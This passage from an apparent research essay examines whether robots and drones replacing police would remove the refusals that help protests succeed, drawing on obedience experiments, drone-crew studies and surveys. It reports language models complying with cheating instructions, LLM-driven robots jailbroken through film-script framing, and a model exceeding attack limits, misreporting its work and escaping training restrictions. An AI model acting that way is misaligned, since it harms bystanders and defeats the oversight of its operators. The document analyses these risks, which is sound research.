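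GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame* describes a research project on why generals make different choices in such crises. Its case studies of Burma, Sudan and East Germany found that dictators fell when they could not convincingly promise military leaders money and influence or threaten them with severe enough punishment.

### Nepal, Madagascar and Iran

More recent uprisings show the same variety, although the inside story of each is still thin.

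In Nepal, police fired on young people protesting corruption and a ban on social media platforms on 8 September 2025, and at least 19 people died. The shooting backfired, and the next day crowds burned government buildings and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took over security, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became head of an interim government. Machines that fired on command would not obviously have kept Oli in office, since some of the police fired anyway, but machines that could hold the streets on the second day might have.

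In Madagascar, an army unit called CAPSAT urged other forces not to shoot and joined protesters in the capital on 11 October 2025. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and one of the unit's colonels, Michael Randrianirina, took power within days. Rajoelina had himself come to power in 2009 with the unit's help. CAPSAT mainly handles personnel and supplies. A government that automated its riot police would still need people to do that work, and they could still help to overthrow it. Protesters also run a risk when they rely on soldiers who refuse to shoot, since in this case those soldiers took power themselves.

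In Iran, security forces killed thousands of people during a crackdown in January 2026. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, including members of its own forces, and human rights groups put the toll much higher. No large unit is publicly known to have changed sides, though the authorities cut off the internet, so individuals could easily have shirked orders unnoticed. But what is known suggests that Iran's rulers had enough people willing to obey, and that using machines instead would have done little to reduce disobedience.

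### Refusals that would survive automation

If a government had replaced only its front-line officers with machines that worked and obeyed, some of these refusals would still have been possible.

| Decision | Who made it | What followed | With machines on the front line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig: call off the attack | Police chief and minister | The march went ahead | Still possible, but with less reason |
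| Leipzig: stay at home | Individual militiamen | Units arrived at about half strength | Gone |
| Beijing: refuse to lead troops | Army commander | Leaders replaced him | Still possible, and still easy to overcome |
| Beijing: fake a radio fault | Division commander | His division stayed in the suburbs | Possible only if superiors could not track the machines |
| Belgrade: leave the parliament | Individual police officers | The crowd took the building | Gone |
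| Belgrade: keep the army out | Army chief, by Ilić's account | The army did not attack | Still possible |
| Egypt: abandon the president | Generals | Mubarak fell | Still possible |
| Syria: desert | Individual soldiers | The army lost men to the rebels | Gone |
| Madagascar: join the protesters | An administrative unit | The president fled | Still possible |

By this count, automation would still allow most of the refusals by commanders but would eliminate most of those by individuals. But commanders' decisions often depend on what they expect from their subordinates. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Milosevic's final days* cites unnamed sources who said that Milošević asked for a crackdown and was told that a mutiny was simmering in the police and army. The people who told him this may have believed it or may have wanted an excuse to do nothing, but in either case they could not have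 said it about machines. A general who dislikes an order can now blame his men's unreliability. With an automated force, he would have to object in his own name, as Xu Qinxian did, and risk the same punishment.

Live coverage can also deter commanders from attacking a crowd. Binnendijk and Marovic report that during Ukraine's protests against a rigged election in 2004, President Leonid Kuchma was personally unwilling to order a crackdown, but an order still came from his headquarters to mobilise 10,000 interior ministry troops and hand out live ammunition. The opposition had arranged for a friendly television channel to show Kyiv's main square live all night, when the crowd was smallest and an attack most tempting. Viewers would have seen an attack by machines just as clearly and known whom to blame, so live coverage would still restrain commanders who used robots, as long as protesters could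 keep the cameras on.

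## Studies of how people use force face to face, at a distance and through machines

In Belgrade, some officers reportedly ran because they thought they saw neighbours in the crowd. In Beijing, residents argued with soldiers until commanders withdrew the troops. If people find it hard to hurt someone in front of them, police who work through machines should find it easier, and a machine that acts alone would have no reluctance. Psychologists and sociologists have tested parts of this reasoning, though seldom with police officers.

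### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning, held mostly at Yale University. Each volunteer played a "teacher" who was told to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was secretly working with Milgram and received no shocks. When volunteers hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue. Milgram counted volunteers as obedient if they reached 450 volts.

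Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled the 21 in which reaching 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 volunteers in those versions, 44 per cent reached 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
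| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads the questions | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
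| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Obedience fell by half between the version in which volunteers heard the learner's cries from another room and the one in which they had to touch the learner. Haslam and colleagues found that closeness reduced obedience even after they accounted for other differences between the versions. But hearing cries through a wall made almost no difference, and obedience dropped only when the learner was in the same room.

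None of these versions matches the position of a drone operator, who is far away but may see the person in detail. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) came closer in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, where they replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. Participants all knew she was not real, but those who could see and hear her still tended to react as though she were. An operator who sees a person clearly on camera may therefore regain some of the reluctance to use force that distance removes.

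Distance from the person giving orders had the opposite effect. When the experimenter left, obedience fell to 23 per cent, and some volunteers gave weak shocks while telling him by telephone that they were raising the voltage. A log of each shock would have exposed this shirking. A riot officer stands close to the crowd and often far from his commander, whereas a drone operator may sit far from the crowd with a supervisor nearby. Milgram's results suggest that both changes would make the operator more obedient.

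When volunteers only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks, 93 per cent kept going. This supports Berkowitz's claim that the programmers and electricians behind the machines can justify their jobs more easily than the people who do the violence. The result comes from one version of the experiment with 40 people, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

### What the volunteers believed

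Milgram's critics doubt that his volunteers thought they were hurting anyone. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to interviews that the experimenter recorded with 91 volunteers, 46 obedient and 45 defiant, right after their sessions. Most were sceptical that anyone had come to serious harm, according to The Psychologist. In a later analysis of Milgram's unpublished data, researchers interpreted the volunteers' dominant reactions as defiance, empathy and altruism (PsyPost, 2019).

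Participants could more easily suspect a trick when the learner was behind a wall than when they were holding his hand to a metal plate, so disbelief may also explain part of the effect of distance. Police who drop tear gas know that the gas is real, but they may still persuade themselves that a "less-lethal" weapon does no serious harm. Someone who watches from above and never hears the coughing could believe this for longer.

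*Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, by Robbins, discusses a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy re-coded recordings of 136 sessions from four versions of Milgram's experiment similar to the basic one. Volunteers were supposed to follow five steps for each question. None of the "obedient" volunteers did so throughout, and nearly half of their shock sequences broke at least one rule, according to PsyPost (2026). Some read the next question aloud while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it. These volunteers kept giving shocks while undermining the learning experiment that was meant to justify the shocks. Police can similarly fire gas as ordered but skip the warning that should come first.

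Milgram also adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, according to historical research that *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) cites. His percentages are therefore poor evidence of how often people obey in general. Comparisons between versions of his experiment are more useful, although a difference of three or four people is weak evidence that the versions had different effects.

Modern replications of Milgram's experiment stop earlier for ethical reasons. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) used ten switches, ending at 150 volts. In the version closest to Milgram's, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten. They expected people to obey less if they had first taught the learner, and the results partly confirmed this, so even a short acquaintance may make it harder to hurt someone.

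Other researchers avoid the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. In *When the brain says "No!"*, a recorded voice ordered people in each trial to give another person a mildly painful shock or withhold it, and they earned five euro cents for each shock they gave. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) reports results for 53 military officer cadets, all of whom refused at least once. In the study's two runs, 62 and 66 per cent of cadets spared the victim in at least a tenth of trials, compared with 75 and 71 per cent of civilians in earlier research.

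The cadets were also better at holding back when told to. Five civilians repeatedly gave shocks against orders, and no cadets did. Military training may make people less likely to soften or exceed orders, although the army may also attract or select people who already behave this way. Either way, the result gives some support to the argument that more obedient forces, including robots, could reduce violence when their orders are mild.

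### Fear in the street

Laboratory experiments do not expose volunteers to the danger of a real fight. The American sociologist Randall Collins studied photographs, videos and accounts of real fights for his book *Violence* (2008) and concluded that most confrontations go no further than shouting and shoving. People tend to match one another's moods and movements, and attacking someone face to face goes against this tendency. The resulting strain, which Collins calls confrontational tension, makes people freeze, swing wildly or miss.

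Some of his evidence from war is weak. He drew on the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that at most about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. Other historians have questioned whether Marshall ever collected the data to support this claim. The evidence from videos of street fights doesn't depend on Marshall's figures.

In Collins's account, confrontational tension holds people back from violence, whereas the usual idea is that a soldier's conscience stops him. This tension would interfere with a lawful arrest as much as with a massacre, and people can get round it without changing their minds about what is right. They can attack someone who is already on the ground, draw support from a cheering group, or fire from too far away to see a face, as remote control allows every operator to do.

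Tension can also make police more violent. In what Collins calls a forward panic, people who have long been tense or frightened suddenly see the other side weaken or run, and they rush at it in a frenzy. He used the idea to explain why Los Angeles police beat Rodney King after a car chase in 1991. The troops who fired into the crowd in Beijing without an order may have been in a similar state.

Anne Nassauer, a German sociologist, looked for the moment when demonstrations turn violent. In *Effective crowd policing* (2015), she compared 30 peaceful and violent protests in the United States and Germany. For a later book, she used more than 1,000 visual recordings, interviews and observation alongside police, according to Schweitzer Online.

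She found that the way events unfold explains protest violence better than the motives people bring. In *Order, breakdown and the dynamics of protest violence*, a 2019 interview with This Is Hell!, she described how police mismanagement, one side crossing into the other's territory and a lack of communication combine to leave both sides unsure what to expect. Both become afraid, and violence usually breaks out then.

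Suppose a march turns one street too early because the organisers misread the map. The police think the crowd is trying to surround them, nobody has the march leader's phone number, and an officer lashes out. A robot would not be afraid of being surrounded, but it could not sort out the mistake unless someone had built it to negotiate or an operator spoke through it. The officers following behind to make arrests would be as frightened as before. Machines would remove one source of fear but might worsen the lack of communication, another of Nassauer's conditions.

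Her evidence comes from two democracies, where police seldom have orders to crush a protest by any means. Researchers also have to infer fear from faces and posture. Still, her findings and Collins's both suggest that closeness doesn't only restrain violence. An officer a metre from a protester is more likely to hesitate than one far away, but also more likely to panic.

### Drone crews

Military drone crews are the largest group of people who have used lethal force through a screen. If distance made killing easy, they should suffer little from having killed.

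Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) found that US Air Force drone pilots had mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age and length of service. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed Air Force drone operators and found symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in a small minority, a smaller share than is typical among troops returning from deployment.

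These crews worked bad shifts and long hours as well as killing people, so the studies cannot show how much of their distress came from using force. Pilots also have a reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them flying. Still, the results are evidence against the view that operators treat the job as a video game. A drone crew may watch a man for days, see him play with his children, kill him and then stay to count the dead.

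The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid applying their own moral standards to what they do. They blame a superior, use a bland word for killing, or regard the victim as less than human. Drone work makes some of these easier. A pilot flies the aircraft, a second person aims the laser, analysts elsewhere decide who is on the screen, and a commander approves the strike, so each can think that someone else was responsible.

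Distress and disengagement matter for protest because they might affect whether an operator refuses orders. Neither study counted refusals, but the crews they describe mostly kept flying, which suggests that people can suffer from their work without disobeying. In 2015, four former US Air Force drone personnel publicly urged President Obama to rethink drone strikes. Their appeal shows that remote operators can turn against their work, but they made it after leaving the service.

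Riot-drone operators might also know the people on their screens, unlike American crews, who watched strangers in distant countries. An officer in a control room in Tirana could be watching the streets he grew up in and see his cousin there. In Milgram's experiments, only 3 of 20 people kept shocking a friend or relative, even when that person was in another room. A government could reduce the risk that officers refuse by having those in one city operate the drones over another.

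### Cheating through people and through AI

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave the same dishonest instructions to people and to AI systems and compared how often each complied. They ran 13 experiments in all, with more than 8,000 participants.

Most of the studies used a game in which a participant sees ten die rolls and reports the results, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Anyone who reports a six every time earns the most money but is lying.

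The first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, concerned the people giving instructions. Among those who reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest. Others passed the job to a simple program, and the way they instructed it made a large difference:

- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to state which number the program should report for each roll.
- About half were honest when they chose examples for the program to learn from.
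- About 15 per cent were honest when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

People were much more willing to cheat when they did not have to give explicit instructions to cheat. A minister might likewise hesitate to tell a drone fleet to gas seated students but be comfortable choosing a setting called "restore order by 18:00".

Next, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI system. Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 other people to carry them out. Each human agent could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 received the same instructions. A second set of experiments replaced the dice with earned income that participants had to declare for a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross.

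The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time but differed when told to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | People who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The people writing the instructions did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to in the dice game, and asked them to cheat only slightly more in the tax game. Most of the difference in cheating therefore came from how the agents responded to the instructions.

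Three newer models behaved much like GPT-4 in the dice game. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. The researchers also tested warnings, from a general reminder about fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting. The ban worked best when they placed it at the end of the user's instruction. For a police robot, the equivalent safeguard would depend on the commander adding a ban on the action he was ordering.

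Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. The same paper cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who delegated to other people tended to pick agents who would give the least away, so delegation can serve selfish ends without machines.

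### From cheating to violence

The gap between 42 and 93 per cent is a poor estimate of what a ruler would gain from machines, because the human agents were unsupervised online workers who were following a stranger's note and risked at most 50 cents. Riot officers have commanders, colleagues and careers to consider. In Milgram's basic experiment, with an experimenter in the room, 63 per cent of people gave what looked like dangerous shocks, a higher rate of compliance than the online workers showed for cheating at dice. People under orders may therefore obey more often than these workers did, in which case machines would add less than the gap suggests.

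The AI figures may not apply to the use of force either, because a commercial model ordered to attack a crowd might well refuse. Companies train language models to refuse requests for violence much more thoroughly than requests to misreport a die roll. The models already complied less often when asked to cheat on tax, perhaps because they had learned to treat tax evasion as wrong.

Such refusals are easy to get round. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested robots controlled by language models, including a commercial robot dog. By rewording their requests, for example as part of a film script, they got the robots to take on harmful tasks such as delivering a bomb. A government that owns the machines would not need such tricks if it could have the model retrained. Many riot drones would not need a language model, and software that simply tracks a person and opens a valve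 cannot refuse.

The reason for the gap between people and machines should apply to violence as well as to dice, though nobody can give a percentage for violence. People who refused to cheat gave up money to avoid doing something they thought was wrong. Köbis and colleagues argue that machines have no such moral reluctance, so they comply unless someone has built in a reason not to.

### AI systems that overstep their orders

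By 2026, AI companies were having trouble with systems that did more than they were asked to do. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor because it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and because it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

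The UK's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on which systems it could attack. The model attacked systems outside those limits in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that it may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation.

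These systems write code and use websites, and none is reported to have controlled a police robot. But their faults show how a machine can be both more compliant and less predictable than an officer. It can attempt whatever its controller asks, but may do so in ways the controller could not have foreseen. Compliance and predictability hardly differ in the dice game, because the only way to cheat fully is to report a six every time. They can differ much more when a machine is told to clear a square, because there are thousands of ways to do it.

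A commander might order a square emptied by six o'clock without mentioning the hospital on the corner. Some of his officers may refuse to go, and the others will probably know that they should not gas the hospital's courtyard. An autonomous machine would not refuse, and it might gas the courtyard because people had gathered there. The commander could add a rule about hospitals, but he would have to think of it first, and the British tests suggest that a capable system may sometimes break a rule even after interpreting it correctly.

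Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. A cautious robot that halted at every surprise would get stuck at the first barricade, while one persistent enough to find a way round might drive through someone's home. A government that bought robots because its officers kept finding reasons to stop would probably choose the persistent kind.

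A machine that exceeds its orders does not protect protesters as an officer does by refusing to fire or aiming high, and it may hurt people whom even the ruler wanted to leave alone. The ruler could also face the consequences of a massacre he had not ordered and could not easily blame on an undisciplined sergeant. If the machine also misreported its actions, he might learn what it had done from a protester's phone footage.

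A human supervisor with a stop button might not react in time to stop a police drone. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was meant to stay offline during training found a gap in its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A police control room would presumably react faster, but a drone can empty a gas canister over a crowd in seconds.

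## Experiments and surveys on how protesters and the public react

A drone that clears a square may frighten protesters into staying away, or it may anger them into returning the next day with more people, which would leave the government worse off. Fear raises people's threshold for joining a protest, and anger lowers it. Researchers have studied both reactions, but mostly with human police or with machines unrelated to policing.

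Fairly direct evidence shows that fear discourages dissent. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientist Lauren Young worked with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. Some did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, and the rest did a neutral one. The frightened group became much less willing to take part in dissent and more pessimistic about it. Both groups lived under the same government and faced the same risks, so the difference came from the fear itself. A drone that looks and sounds frightening could therefore keep people at home even if it seldom hurt anyone, at least until they got used to it.

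### When repression backfires

Gene Sharp called backfire "political jiu-jitsu" because protesters turn the force of an attack against the attacker. In *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014) studied which conditions make backfire likely. They combined global records of extreme government violence against unarmed protests from 1989 to 2011 with data from Chenoweth's research on campaigns, and separated reactions at home from reactions abroad.

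Sutton and colleagues found that a violent crackdown was more likely to bring out more protesters, and to make security forces defect, if a campaign organisation already existed. Prior organisation made no difference to reactions abroad. Among established campaigns, those with their own traditional or online media were more likely to gain supporters after a crackdown and to cause the government trouble internationally. The researchers also identified a selection effect in the campaign data, so these results may not apply to smaller protests.

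Organisation and media would presumably still matter if drones did the killing. A movement with organisers in every district and its own video channel could spread footage of a drone attack as easily as footage of a police attack. But drones, unlike police, cannot defect in disgust, so the same public anger would do the government less damage. Drones that break up a movement's first gatherings may also strike before it has organisation or media, when repression seems least likely to backfire.

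Outrage also depends on bystanders identifying with the people under attack, according to Waging Nonviolence (2018), and often they don't. In an American survey described by the political science site Good Authority, respondents often thought it appropriate for police to shoot at protesters with live ammunition or to "forcibly disappear" them. The researchers wondered whether some people took "disappear" to mean only that police would move protesters somewhere else. Respondents were stricter about torture, which they found proportionate only against people who had taken a hostage, set fires or blown up buildings.

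In experiments in the United States and Israel, the political scientists Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts (2022) found that people saw the same nonviolent protest as more violent, and as needing more policing, when members of an ethnic minority took part. People who already think a crowd deserves force may not care much whether an officer or a drone uses it.

### Blame when a machine does the harm

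In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told American volunteers about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women low ratings, and others read that an algorithm had. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I am outraged by the algorithm's discriminatory actions". The final sample for the main test of outrage was 770 people.

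| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by prejudice | 75 | 59 |
| Intended not to hire women | 75 | 54 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 |

People were outraged by the algorithm, but less than by the human. The difference was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. They then found a clear difference, and found it again in five follow-up studies. The largest of these, with 1,503 people who roughly mirrored the British population, had the smallest effect. If you picked at random one person who had read about the human and one who had read about the algorithm, the first would be more outraged about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

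The gap in outrage disappeared once Bigman and colleagues accounted for how prejudiced people thought the decision-maker was. People were less outraged at the algorithm because they did not think it disliked women. This may not reduce outrage over riot drones in the same way. Few people would think a drone hates students, but a ruler who sends two hundred drones against students has an obvious motive. In another of the experiments, participants were angrier at a biased algorithm if its male programmers worked for a company known for sexism, so the motives people see in a machine's makers can affect how angry they are at the machine.

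The basic finding may not be stable either. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite result about motives from four studies with 1,252 people. As a conference poster, it deserves less weight than the eight studies it contradicts, but Bigman worked on those studies too.

Hiring also differs greatly from using tear gas. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues tested dozens of scenarios, randomly assigning 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. People judged humans more harshly for unfairness, as in the hiring experiments, but judged machines more harshly for physical harm.

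People also tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. When a self-driving car and a human driver had the same accident, participants were more willing to excuse the human. If a government's drone blinded a student, the government might therefore get less sympathy for blaming a software malfunction than for blaming a frightened officer's mistake. It would probably blame the software anyway. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) note that people can use machines to disguise or whitewash their own questionable behaviour.

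In an experiment by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues, a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it towards a single miner. People blamed the human for diverting the train and the robot for failing to. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

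*AI in the Sky* (2019) set the problem in a war. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to choose between firing a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and calling off the strike. Malle and Scheutz (2021), summarising such research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, report that people hold machines and humans to the same standards when asked what each should do. But participants in the missile study blamed the pilot and the machines differently after the decision, apparently because they could more easily see the pilot as part of a chain of command that might justify his choice.

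People can blame a riot police officer for violence even if he says he was following orders, but if a drone did it, they would have to blame someone else. Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to AI tends to push responsibility up the chain of command. A president can sack an officer who beats a student on camera and say he was an exception, but can't shift the blame this way if a drone does it. Bigman and colleagues, however, found that people were less likely to hold a company responsible for discrimination when its algorithm was the cause, and less likely to find it legally liable. Neither study involved a government attacking its opponents, where people may already have firm views about who is to blame.

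### Less anger or more

These findings lead to two opposite predictions about protest. One is that machines would cause less outrage, because viewers would see no cruel officer. Footage of a gas drone shows a canister falling but not the person who decided to drop it, whereas a televised beating shows an officer choosing to hit someone who is already on the ground.

Some of Hidalgo and colleagues' results on surveillance fit this prediction. Participants mildly preferred cameras to security officers at an airport, although they preferred human observers in schools. They disliked a scheme that used AI to score citizens, but they disliked it more when it relied on people reporting one another. The researchers' possible explanations are that people are warier of human observers backed by the state's coercive power, that machines are not vindictive, and that people disapprove of informers.

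The other prediction is that machines would cause more outrage, because a state that sends them would look inhuman. Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robots, asked whether people want to live in a society where police kill with robots. "It feels so deeply dehumanizing and militaristic," he told Shapiro (2022) in an interview for the American broadcaster NPR.

Both predictions can be right at different points. Bigman and colleagues measured anger at the company twice in one experiment, first after people learned who screened the applications and again after they learned about the discrimination. They expected the company that used an algorithm to cause more anger at first but a smaller increase later. The same could apply to a crackdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending riot officers causes 10 units of outrage and each person they injure adds 10 more, while sending robots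 causes 30 units and each injury adds only 6. With two injuries, the robots cause more outrage, 42 units against 30. With five, the totals are equal, and with ten, the officers cause more, 110 against 90. A government that planned to hurt many people would then gain the most from using robots.

But this assumes that people react to an attack on a crowd as they do to unfair hiring. If they react as they did to physical harm in Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios, each injury by a robot would add more outrage than an injury by an officer, and the robots would always provoke more outrage overall. An attack on peaceful protesters is both unfair and physically harmful, so these experiments cannot show which reaction would be stronger.

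Evidence from American cities suggests that police robots can anger the public before they hurt anyone. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots with potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances, according to SFPD's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). After a public backlash, the board banned deadly robots for the time being and sent the original provision back for review, according to Slashdot's *San Francisco Halts 'Killer Robots' Police Policy Following Backlash*. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, by Marcu, Lin and colleagues, reports that the New York police had already cancelled their contract for a robot dog after a backlash.

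Critics of police robots in American cities complained about the cost and danger, and feared the machines' futuristic appearance. According to *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), one description of the robots was "another danger for Black & Latino residents", and police did not always answer requests for information about the robots' purpose. People in these cities could press elected officials to change course, which is much harder under a government that shoots protesters.

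Most machines used against crowds carry less-lethal weapons, which may also provoke less resistance. Fortune (2022) reported that Oakland's police dropped a plan to arm robots with shotguns after public criticism but still intended to equip them with pepper spray.

### What people tell pollsters

San Franciscans who objected to killer robots may still support police drones. In a July 2026 poll, 72 per cent of voters supported police drones and cameras, according to GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026). The polling firm surveyed 662 voters in English and Chinese, with a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. GrowSF campaigns for such policies, and the poll asked about drones that help police watch and follow suspects, so it does not measure support for drones that gas people.

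Polls about weapons mostly cover military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares support for six military uses of AI in nine countries. In every country, people were more favourable on average to the three non-lethal uses than to the three lethal ones, and least favourable to a lethal system without human oversight. Average support for that system fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. People seem to dislike the combination of killing and full autonomy without rejecting it outright.

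Public support for autonomous weapons can depend heavily on how a survey describes them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 41 per cent supported the weapons when told they were offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61 per cent when people were told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that experiments have focused almost entirely on Americans and often used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

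The effect of question wording is a flaw in a poll's design, but a government could exploit it. State television could give the whole country the more favourable framing by calling the protesters terrorists and saying that the drones keep young conscripts safe. Independent media could describe the same drones as weapons against unarmed students, which may be one reason why movements with their own media gain more from repression.

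### Robots that give orders

On 1 May 2026, police in the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 robots on traffic duty for a five-day holiday. The robots issued 11,897 warnings in three days, about 264 per robot per day. Chen Sanchuan, a traffic officer, told the local newspaper that people were "more willing to accept" reminders from the robots than from human officers, according to SOFX's *China Fields First Robot Traffic Police Squad* (2026).

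The manufacturer, SUPCON, later claimed that the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and that monthly cases of riding without a helmet and of vehicles crossing stop lines had fallen by over 40 per cent. It also said that the robots work without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. The Reuters report *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, published by CP24, says that Reuters could not verify the figures and that the city's traffic police did not respond to its questions. The claim that people accept robots more readily therefore comes from a police officer whose force uses them, with supporting figures from their manufacturer.

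Even if he is right, we can infer little about protest from it. A cyclist who gets a polite reminder can put on her helmet and ride away, having lost nothing. She may prefer the robot because it has no gun and cannot arrest her, whereas a human officer might lecture or fine her. She probably also agrees that helmets are sensible. A protester is in the square because she disagrees with the government, and leaving means giving up what she came for. Thousands of people around her are also ignoring the order to leave.

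Laboratory studies of obedience to robots give mixed results. Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba (2013) asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand while either a person or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. The task was so dull that most wanted to stop. Of those supervised by the person, 86 per cent lasted the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent of those supervised by the robot.

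Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2016) found much greater compliance when they staged a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot guide instead of leaving by the way they had come in, although half had just seen it lead them badly. The difference makes sense because people in a smoky corridor want someone to show them the way out, whereas people renaming files want the robot to leave them alone. A protester hearing a drone order her to disperse is more like the people renaming files, but once she smells gas and starts looking for an exit, she is more like the people in the corridor.

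Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, tested a situation closer to police use of force. They showed 200 people a video of an autonomous robot guarding a checkpoint. The robot let two visitors through. When a third man, who looked confused, walked back towards it to scan his badge again, it warned him and then fired a dazzling strobe light at him. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Viewers then rated statements such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". Women trusted the robot more than men did, but *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* cites research in which women were less receptive than men to police robots on patrol, so neither result is a firm basis for conclusions about gender.

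Gallimore and colleagues chose viewers who were not part of the scene because they wanted the public's opinion. None of these experiments put protesters in front of an autonomous machine that could use force on them. An ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it, and volunteers who knew they could stop at any time would not face the choice that protesters face.

### Making friends with the police

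Protesters try to win over security forces by talking to them, bringing them food or putting flowers in their rifles, a practice called fraternisation. In Manila in February 1986, crowds blocked marines whom President Ferdinand Marcos had sent in armoured vehicles against rebel soldiers. Nuns prayed in front of the vehicles, others offered the marines food and cigarettes, and the marines turned back.

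Fraternisation makes it harder for a soldier to use violence, because he would be hurting someone he has just eaten with. It also lets him check what his commanders have told him. If they said that the crowd was full of foreign agents, an hour's conversation with a retired teacher may change his mind. Protesters learn about him too, and everyone nearby can see them interact.

The nurse in the earlier example thought the police were as likely to refuse an order to shoot as to obey it, which gave the movement a 40 per cent chance of success. If she sees officers sharing cigarettes with marchers, she might raise her estimate of the chance of refusal to 80 per cent. The movement's chance of success then rises to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10, or 58 per cent. Her more cautious brother, who will march only if that chance is at least 50 per cent, now joins her. Seeing the police be friendly with marchers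 even once can therefore bring out new protesters before any officer has disobeyed an order.

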